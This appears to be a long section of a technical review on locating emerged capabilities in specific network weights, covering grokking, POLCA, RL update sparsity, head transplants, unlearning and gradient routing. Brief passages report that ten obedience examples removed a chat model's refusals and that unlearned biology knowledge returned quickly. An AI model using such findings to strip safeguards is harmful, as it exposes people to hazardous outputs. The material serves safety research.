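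These experiments locate the mechanism in whole heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined the weights inside heads in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a simplified task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weight settings, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. Each dimension can combine many weights, so three dimensions can involve far more than three weights. They also found that the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so the stage at which a capability appears depends on the training data as well as the mechanism.

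### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37. A small network trained on some of these sums first memorises them and fails on the rest. Much later, it starts to get the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. If a full turn stands for 113, then 100/113 of a turn plus 50/113 of a turn is one full turn and 37/113 of another. To combine angles, the network uses trigonometric identities such as

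cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The network does this at several frequencies at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights, activations and attention. The code is distributed because each wave spans all the input numbers and involves weights for every one. To confirm the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies instead of single weights.

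The details also vary between networks. Changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features a two-layer network learns to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some features over others.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The angle-adding mechanism grows gradually during circuit formation, while the network still fails on sums it hasn't seen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this delay to the memorised answers, which interfere with the general mechanism until cleanup removes enough of them. If we compared checkpoints from just before and just after the jump in accuracy on unseen sums, many of the changed weights would therefore be ones the network was using to memorise sums, and much of the mechanism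 behind the new ability would already be in place. Nanda and colleagues tracked the mechanism's growth with a continuous measure, but they had to understand the mechanism before they could define that measure.

### Which weights lower the loss

Comparing checkpoints shows which weights moved, but not which movements helped lower the loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, measured each weight's contribution with Loss Change Allocation, which computes the path integral for each weight separately at every training step. A weight's value for a step is its gradient entry, taken over the whole training set, times its movement. The value is negative if the movement helped lower the loss and positive if it helped raise it. Since the gradient changes during a step, they average its values at the start, middle and end, weighted 1:4:1. If the weights' values still don't add up to the actual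 change in loss, they divide the step into smaller pieces.

Using the whole training set avoids the minibatch bias in synaptic intelligence, but it takes several passes through the data for every step. Lan and colleagues did this with small image classifiers.

At a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped, and the figure was closest to 50% in the networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. No group of weights helped consistently, because most weights helped at about half of the steps and hurt at the others. In one CIFAR-10 network, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. A change in a weight during a particular window is therefore weak evidence that the change was useful.

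In the same network, changes to the first and last layers' weights had the net effect of raising the loss over the whole of training, in all ten runs. The last layer's weights changed throughout training, but when Lan and colleagues froze them at their random starting values, the training loss ended up lower.

The method also averages over all the training examples, so it can show that a weight lowered the total loss, but not that the weight helped the network learn a particular skill.

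### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, extended Loss Change Allocation by splitting the change in loss by example and by direction in weight space. Their method is called POLCA. For example x and direction b, its main term is

(gradient on x along b) × (movement of the weights along b).

A smaller second term corrects for curvature.

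Splitting a change in loss by direction can give a clearer result than splitting it by weight. Suppose an example's gradient for two weights is (5, −4), and both weights fall by 1. Loss Change Allocation assigns a decrease of 5 to the first weight and an increase of 4 to the second, although the weights moved together and the loss fell by 1. POLCA can assign the whole decrease to the direction (1, 1) and none to (1, −1), because the weights did not move along (1, −1).

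Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions by computing, at regular points in training, where the loss curved most steeply. They discarded any along which the average loss did not fall, then grouped tokens whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

The method was tested on a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer need a carried 1, and the test checked whether any method would group these digits together without information about carrying. In the table, a "hidden breakthrough" is a sharp improvement that comes after the average loss has levelled off.

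| What the grouping used | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each token | 52% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation (single weights) | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA (directions) | 97% | 36% |

So directions revealed the carrying skill more clearly than single weights did. The first column gives only the purest group, which favors methods that form more groups. That doesn't fully explain the result, though, because one group along POLCA's second direction was already 90% carries.

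They also trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical label could describe. One group contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way, so changing the weights in a way that helps with one construction can evidently hurt another.

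POLCA shows when movement in a direction lowered the loss on carrying digits. To find out whether the finished model still relies on that direction, someone would have to remove it and test the model. Kangaslahti and colleagues also warn that a direction could combine several concepts. They say the method needs frequent checkpoints, and ways of choosing directions that take less compute, before it can work on large models.

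### The local learning coefficient

A solution is degenerate if the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how degenerate it is. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's form a region, and as ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution.

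| Loss | Nearby settings within ε | λ | Curvature for each weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | A disc with area πε | 1 | 2 |
| (a + b − 2)² | A strip with width proportional to √ε | 0.5 | 2 |

The curvature for single weights is the same in both cases, so an importance score based on it can't distinguish them, but the coefficient λ can. In the second case, a can change freely as long as b makes up for it, so the pair has a redundancy that neither weight has alone. However, λ doesn't identify which of the two the network could do without, and in this example neither weight can be singled out.

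*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the coefficient as transformers learn two kinds of task. Distinct periods of change in degeneracy coincided with changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence of a fundamental link between degeneracy and development.

The coefficient could thus help determine when a capability appeared, even if the average loss doesn't show it. But it is a single number for the whole network, so changes in it don't show which weights are responsible.

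### Reinforcement learning and sparse updates

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model typically generates its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The skills it learns this way are usually deliberate training targets, so they aren't emerged capabilities in the sense used here. But if RL changed only a few weights, those weights would be good candidates for carrying what the model learned.

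*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, where a difference of up to 0.00001 counted as no change. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. The changes from RL were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix, and the change to each matrix was nearly full rank.

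They then returned to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed. In two tests with different algorithms, the average score was slightly higher than after full training (41.9 versus 40.3, and 72.2 versus 69.8). Training those weights was therefore enough to learn the task, given the rest of the network. But they were identified from a completed run, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have identified them beforehand.

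Mukherjee and colleagues also found that when two runs used different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce. Ordinary fine-tuning on such text also left about 90% of the weights unchanged.

Later work suggests that many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small to show after the bf16 rounding that Aguilar noticed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest visible change at about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, roughly 13 times the learning rate of 0.000003 that the paper gives as typical. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) also points to rounding, and reports that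 plain gradient descent changes far fewer weights than Adam with weight decay.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a test suited to bf16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They don't attribute all of it to rounding, because the software accumulates small updates in a more precise format. They argue that the structure of the pretrained network steers RL towards certain weights, and that rounding exaggerates the pattern.

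The evidence comes from a comparison of five models that started from the same network and went through RL with different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, for example, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. RL also tended to change small weights and avoid those that LIFT selects from each matrix's strongest directions. Rounding probably explains part of this preference.

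Zhu and colleagues also rotated or rearranged the weights of two layers without changing the network's function. After RL, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an unaltered run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. A rotation mixes many weights, so a position in the new matrix no longer corresponds to a single position in the old one. The set of changed weights therefore depends on how a network represents its function, even when the function and the training task are the same. This makes it hard to treat that set as the location of a capability.

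Even if the updates to two models fall on weights in similar positions, they can differ in direction. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the directions of updates in different RL models and concludes that the updates take more or less random shortcuts, whereas those from ordinary fine-tuning follow shared directions.

### Fisher scores and random masks in RL

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation based on Fisher information. In RL, the expected gradient for weight i is the average of two factors multiplied together: the reward minus its average for that prompt, and the derivative of the answer's log-probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't exceed the product of the factors' typical sizes, so

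|gᵢ| ≤ (typical spread of rewards) × √Fᵢᵢ.

If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the standard deviation of the reward is at most 0.5. A weight with a Fisher value of 0.0004 then has an expected gradient of magnitude at most 0.01, whatever the task.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with mathematics problems. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients. They then trained only weights selected by initial Fisher value. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85.2% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 98.8%. At every size, training these weights clearly worked better than training the same number of randomly chosen ones.

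Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound applies to gradients at one moment, not to the total change in a weight. Adam and rounding also affect which weights visibly change, so the weights that do may not be the ones with the largest gradients.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found that Fisher scores may not be necessary. They trained a random 1% of the weights in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Nearly all of the 20 random masks matched or beat full training on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. Any two masks had an overlap of about 0.005, as expected by chance. Performance fell sharply only when they trained 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

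They raised the learning rate 100-fold for the 1% masks, which may partly explain why random masks did so much better here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Training also collapsed more often with random masks. The result still shows that RL can build much the same skill from many almost separate sets of weights. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest this works because only a few directions matter for changing the model's behaviour (about 44 in one of their models), and a large enough random set of weights can move the model along all of them.

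If so, the weights that happened to change in one run were sufficient for learning the skill, but nothing distinguished them beforehand. The model produced by that run may still depend on them.

### Why change and storage can differ

A new ability can rely on weights that didn't change when it appeared. Suppose a network's output is a × b × x. Early training sets a to 2 for some other purpose while b stays at 0. Later, b rises to 1 and a new ability appears. Only b changed at that point, so the fall in loss is attributed entirely to b. But setting a to zero would also destroy the ability, so a method that protected only the weights that changed would leave a unprotected.

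Later training can move an ability to other parts of the network. The first-layer heads that briefly helped with predictions are a small example. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that a network can keep the same overall method for a task while the components that carry it out change. In that case, a mask based on the stage when the ability first appeared would protect components that no longer carry it out.

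A weight can also change during training and later return to its original value, as about 8% of the weights did in one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs. These weights could easily differ between two intermediate checkpoints, even though they would look unchanged between the first and last.

### Transplanting weights from a later checkpoint

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the weights of a single attention head could give a model from early in training an ability it lacked. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". For a time early in training, Pythia models tend to choose the repeated name, "John", instead. At its lowest point, the 160-million-weight model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily.

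This happened because some heads already copied the repeated name into the prediction while the head that later suppresses it was barely active. At the low point, the suppressing head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later, it gave 85%.

Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point, leaving every other weight unchanged. In a separate test, they replaced the head's output in the finished model with an average, so that it no longer depended on the particular sentence. They measured the model's preference between the two names as the difference in their raw scores.

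| Model size | Share of the total improvement in preference after transplant | Accuracy of early model after transplant | Accuracy of finished model without the head's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.3% | 68.7% | 78% |
| 410 million | 67.9% | 89.3% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 40.5% | 81.0% | 99% |

The transplant is the most direct evidence in this section that weights that changed during training can carry a capability. In the smallest model, the head contains about 197,000 weights, roughly 0.1% of the total, yet transplanting them more than doubled the accuracy. But the head supplied only part of the ability, and the finished models could mostly choose the right name without it. In the largest model, removing the head's response barely reduced accuracy, although it still weakened the preference for the right name.

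The timing of the change would have been a poor guide to how much of the head to protect. In the smallest model, nearly four-fifths of the head's final direct effect on the repeated name developed after the ability had begun to appear. The effect was −1.3 a thousand steps after the low point, when performance was starting to recover, and −6.2 at the end of training.

Some parts of the network reversed their role during training. At the low point, disrupting the model's internal state at the second "John" strengthened its preference for the right name. In the finished model, the same disruption almost eliminated its ability to choose correctly. A score computed at the early checkpoint could therefore mark a component as harmful even though the finished model depends on it.

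Dahiya and Blondin chose the head for its effect in the finished model, not for how much it had changed. Their result shows that a head known to matter had learned something useful. It doesn't show that the most-changed weights are the ones that matter, which is harder to establish. One could test that claim by selecting weights only by how much they changed during the recovery, transplanting them, and comparing the result with a transplant of the same number of randomly chosen weights.

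*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copies whole layers from a reasoning model into a matching instruction-tuned model, with no further training. Moving the copied block through the network shows how its effect depends on position, but each block contains too many weights to tell which ones matter. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) instead swaps fine-tuned components into the original model one token at a time, to find where in a sentence the model uses newly learned facts. Both methods require two networks with the same architecture, and tracing an ability that emerged in pretraining also requires checkpoints from that period. Much of this work uses Pythia because it has 154 public checkpoints per model.

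## What evidence would show that a method makes the distinction?

Dahiya and Blondin already knew which attention head to transplant. An importance score has to identify such weights without that knowledge, and it can appear to succeed for reasons unrelated to the capability. A fair test has to rule those reasons out.

### A test protocol

Suppose a researcher has a trained model, an importance score, reference data, and a capability, such as arithmetic, that the reference data don't specifically cover. Each requirement below rules out a different error.

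1. Fix the score, the number of weights and the pass mark before looking at any results. Otherwise the researcher can try many combinations and report the luckiest. If 20 independent combinations are all worthless and each has a 5% chance of looking good by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.
2. Compare the mask with random masks that freeze the same number of weights in every matrix. Otherwise a score can win just by favouring the right layers. A stricter control shuffles the scores within each column, so that it also freezes the same number of weights for each input. In Aguilar's tests, ranking the inputs alone did almost as well as the full score, so a score could easily pass the looser control and fail this one.
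3. Tune the training separately for each mask, and compare retention at equal acquisition. Otherwise a mask can retain more simply because the model learned less.
4. Test abilities that are absent from the reference data. Otherwise the score may protect only what the researcher thought to include.
5. Remove all the low-scoring weights together and test the model on hard tasks. Removing weights one at a time misses backup copies, and easy tasks can hide damage. For a protection method, the researcher should also shift all the low-scoring weights by the amounts that training on several unrelated tasks produces.
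6. Repeat the test with new reference samples and new training seeds. Otherwise the result may depend on one lucky sample or run. Individual weights in separately trained networks don't correspond, so across networks the researcher should compare the results and not the masks.

If arithmetic survives the removal of every low-scoring weight, the high-scoring weights are sufficient for it, but they may not be specific to it.

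### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists typically look for a double dissociation to show that two abilities, such as speech and memory, depend on different parts of the brain. This means finding one injury that impairs speech but spares memory, and another that impairs memory but spares speech.

To look for one in a network, a researcher can score the weights separately on arithmetic and translation. Set A contains the weights that rank in the top 1% for arithmetic but not for translation, and set B the reverse. The figures below are invented.

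| Weights removed | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Set A | 25% | 78% |
| Set B | 77% | 30% |
| Random set of the same size | 76% | 77% |

The result for set A would not be enough by itself, because arithmetic might be more fragile, so that any serious damage would affect it first. Removing set B harms translation but leaves arithmetic almost intact, which rules out this explanation.

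Merullo and colleagues showed half of this pattern. Their edit removed low-curvature directions, which harmed arithmetic but spared Boolean logic. The other half would be a different edit that harms Boolean logic but spares arithmetic.

The test could also turn out like this, again with invented figures.

| Weights removed | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Set A | 30% | 35% |
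| Set B | 33% | 31% |
| Random set of the same size | 76% | 77% |

Here the scores pick out important weights, since removing random ones does little harm. But neither set is specific to one ability. The whole network may depend on these weights, as it does on super weights, or each weight may store part of both abilities. Freezing them could still protect arithmetic, so the scores might work well in a protection method, but they would not help someone who wanted to delete one ability and keep the other.

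If removing either set did no harm, the weights might be unneeded, or other weights might be able to do the same job. Recomputing the scores after the removal would help distinguish these two cases.

### Lost scores and lost capabilities

A model can fail a test and still have the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Zheng, Cai and colleagues studied this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), using 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people who were new to it.

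Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of this last stage's 62,500 steps. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, fine-tuned each one for a single pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The facts are invented, so training on one half can't teach the model the answers to the other. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half was still nearly 100% for the checkpoint 150 steps into the stage and 96% for the final one.

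Without this practice, final accuracy was about 20%. The true gap is probably larger, because answers needed only a correct first token to count toward the 20%, but had to be entirely correct to count toward the 96%.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the model kept the facts but lost task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task. They found something similar in LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, which went from refusing 100% of harmful requests to refusing 0% after training on ten examples designed to make it obedient. Training on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

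They also compared several protection methods on the invented people.

| Method | Original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Freeze the bottom seven layers and stop early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Reuse 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing whole layers worked much better than EWC and needed no score for individual weights. If a score's frozen weights happened to be mostly in the bottom layers, its mask could therefore beat an evenly spread random mask without identifying any important weights within a layer. To rule this out, the random masks have to freeze the same number of weights in each layer as the score's mask.

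The same experiments show why methods have to be compared at equal acquisition. Another method subtracts part of the early weight change from the trained model. With this method, the model retained 30.8% on the original questions when it scored 95.8% on the new ones, but only 22.6% when it scored 99.4%.

Since 96% of the answers were recoverable without any protection, the methods in the table probably differ mainly in how well they preserved the model's way of answering rather than in how many facts they saved. Retention scores in other studies could be ambiguous in the same way.

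A relearning test can help show whether a model has lost knowledge or only fails to express it. After removing or overwriting a set of weights, the researcher briefly fine-tunes the model on half of the test items and measures accuracy on the other half. If the items are unrelated facts and accuracy recovers on the second half, the model still had those facts before the fine-tuning.

Arithmetic needs a further control, because a model can learn to add from half of the sums and then solve the rest. The researcher should give the same training to a comparable model that never had the ability. If the damaged model recovers much faster than the other model learns, part of the ability must have survived.

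Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They then counted the fine-tuning steps needed to bring its loss on biology articles down to that of a model trained on everything.

| How they removed biology | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
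| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science | 350 |
| Confining biology to chosen weights, then deleting them | 350 |

RMU disrupts a model's internal signals on a chosen topic, but the model recovered quickly, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. A model with the chosen weights deleted relearned biology about as slowly as models that had seen little of it. It was also slightly worse on other topics, which may have slowed its recovery.

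### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Some studies justify their choice of weights by changing those weights and showing that the model's behaviour changes as intended. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

Causal tracing locates facts in a model. The experimenter adds noise to the model's representation of a name, such as "the Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts the right city. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original internal signals in a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers brings the right answer back, those layers carried information about the fact.

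Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward matrix, to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly with a falsehood. They repeated this in nine layers. If editing works best where the model stores the fact, the edits should have succeeded most in layers with strong tracing effects. But the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, the standard place for ROME edits to GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13.

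One weakness is that ROME left little variation to explain, since its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Success varied more with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some of them do. They conclude only that tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong.

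A protection method that freezes the weights storing a fact doesn't prevent training from overriding that fact by changing other weights. PIECE gives a model a skill by training a small set of weights, but those weights aren't necessarily where the model already stored similar skills.

A later study, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), shows that even a random control can mislead. It used Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had picked out the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared it with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did much better than the random sets, many of which had no noticeable effect.

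They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained separately for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer. They also trained edits for 24 single heads. Five worked just as well, although none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

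The original comparison favoured the chosen heads because the same activity statistics determined both which heads to edit and how. A comparison of masks can be similarly unfair if the researcher tunes the learning rate for the scored mask and reuses it for the random one.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) point out in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* that deletion is less vulnerable to this problem. Training can build a new behaviour almost anywhere, but switching neurons off gives an experimenter far less freedom. They looked for the neurons behind passages that a model had memorised. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that their best method selected made the model forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage on average. But it also damaged other memorised passages, so the neurons were not specific to the target passage.

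### Networks with a known answer

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which weights carry a capability, so importance scores can't be checked against the correct answer. Researchers have built networks in which these weights are known.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that translates human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. The programmer therefore knows what each part of the network does. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, provide 121 such programs with their weights. (GPT-4-turbo wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, so people had to write the rest.)

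Such networks would allow a direct test of the two-copies problem. A researcher could build the same mechanism into a network twice and check whether a score marks both copies as unneeded. But a compiled network has no training history, so a path-integral score can't be computed for it. These networks are also much simpler than real language models, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

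Chang and colleagues tested scoring methods on real language models by choosing which neurons would store a memorised sentence. They used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose 1% of the feed-forward neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then counted how many of these neurons each scoring method ranked in its top 1%.

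| Scoring method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a nearly on-or-off mask for all neurons | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| Learn a graded mask for all neurons | 48.1% | 19.3% | 37.0% |
| Switch off one neuron at a time | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Size of the neuron's contribution | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
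| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Every method beat random choice. Switching off one neuron at a time directly measures whether the model can do without it, but in GPT2-XL this found only 4.1% of the planted neurons. The methods that learned a mask for all neurons together found about five to seven times as many. This is evidence against scores that judge each weight separately, including the Fisher diagonal.

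However, the benchmark didn't include the Fisher diagonal itself or a path integral over training. Integrated gradients, which *LoKI* adapted, don't count as a path integral over training because they are computed on a finished network.

The answer key lists only the weights that changed, but the new sentence may also depend on weights that did not, like a in the earlier example where the output is a × b × x. The benchmark would count a score as wrong for ranking such weights highly.

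*LACUNA* (2026) plants answers in individual weights, which is closer to what protection methods score. It divides invented personal profiles into six groups and trains each group's details into its own non-overlapping set of weights. It does this to measure how precisely unlearning methods find the right weights, but researchers could use the same models to test importance scores.

### Training that puts a capability in chosen weights

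*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that plants a capability during initial training by controlling which weights each example can change. For text on a chosen topic, a mask blocks the gradient from most of the network, so the model learns the topic mainly in a designated region. Deleting that region should then remove the model's knowledge of the topic.

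They tried this on a model with 700 million weights, directing 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of eight layers. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the damage didn't at first look specific to biology. They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and 20 steps on two of the biology texts. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

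The deletion had evidently disrupted the whole network, which hid the more lasting loss of biology. Researchers who remove weights to look for a double dissociation should therefore retest the model after a short repair on neutral text.

Shilov and colleagues used a newer version of the method in the biology experiment. Training on biology articles could change only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. The model also trained on some other articles with these parts switched off, so that it learned to work without them.

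They used a smaller model, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, to test how well this confines a capability. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so training on it could change any weight. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 0.7% of that unlabelled text.

The same study comes close to testing an importance score against a known answer. Shilov and colleagues took single examples in each language and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights in each group of weights. Fisher information averages squared gradients, so it should behave similarly.

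Spanish text produced larger gradients in the Spanish weights than in the English ones, as expected if gradient size is a good score. But the English weights had gradients of similar size for both languages, so a score based on gradient size could rank many of them as important for Spanish, even though they hold little Spanish on their own.

This may not be a mistake, because Spanish text also passes through the English weights and the model may need them to process it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. They compared whole groups of weights, but a test of the distinction would have to rank individual weights.

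### Would success carry over to ordinary models?

If a score can't identify the weights that carry a capability in a network built to keep that capability separate, it is unlikely to identify them in an ordinary network. Success in the purpose-built network would be weaker evidence, because ordinary training doesn't reward keeping capabilities separate.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They used gradient routing to make 16 of the numbers represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 represent 5 to 9. A separate network given only the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is close to a double dissociation, although it concerns the network's internal signals rather than its weights.

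Without routing, a network trained on only one of these groups of digits could also reconstruct the other with little error, so the two groups evidently share most of their features. In an ordinary network, a score might fail to separate the groups because few features are specific to either one.

A more realistic test would vary how much the capabilities share weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) offers a way to do this by adding a small module for each capability to every feed-forward block. Text about a capability always trains its module, and also trains the shared core with a probability that the developer sets. A higher probability makes the model better at the capability but spreads it more widely. A researcher could train a series of models with different settings to find the level of sharing at which a score stops working.

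*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to models with up to 32 billion weights, so model size need not be an obstacle. But it directs the learning into adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen pretrained model. Finding a behaviour in an adapter is much easier than finding an ability that emerged in the original weights during pretraining.

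### What the main studies tested

No study in the table below meets all the requirements. The table omits the first requirement, fixing choices in advance, because a paper can't show this without a published plan. It also omits repetition, of which Aguilar did the most.

| Study | Comparison for the choice of weights | Acquisition | Tests beyond the reference data | Treatment of low-scoring weights |
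|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguilar | Random masks matched by matrix | Nearly equal | Yes, but only multiple choice | Trained together |
| Wang and colleagues (PIECE) | Other methods, no random mask | Measured, but unequal | Programming, although one new task involved code | Frozen |
| Song and colleagues | EWC, no uniform penalty | Measured, but unequal | No, general text for both | Trained under a weak penalty |
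| Yin and colleagues (Junk DNA) | Other pruning scores | No new task in the main tests | Magnitude needs no reference data | Removed together, with hard tasks |
| Merullo and colleagues | Other ways of editing | No new task | Yes, including arithmetic and logic | Removed together as directions, with hard tasks |
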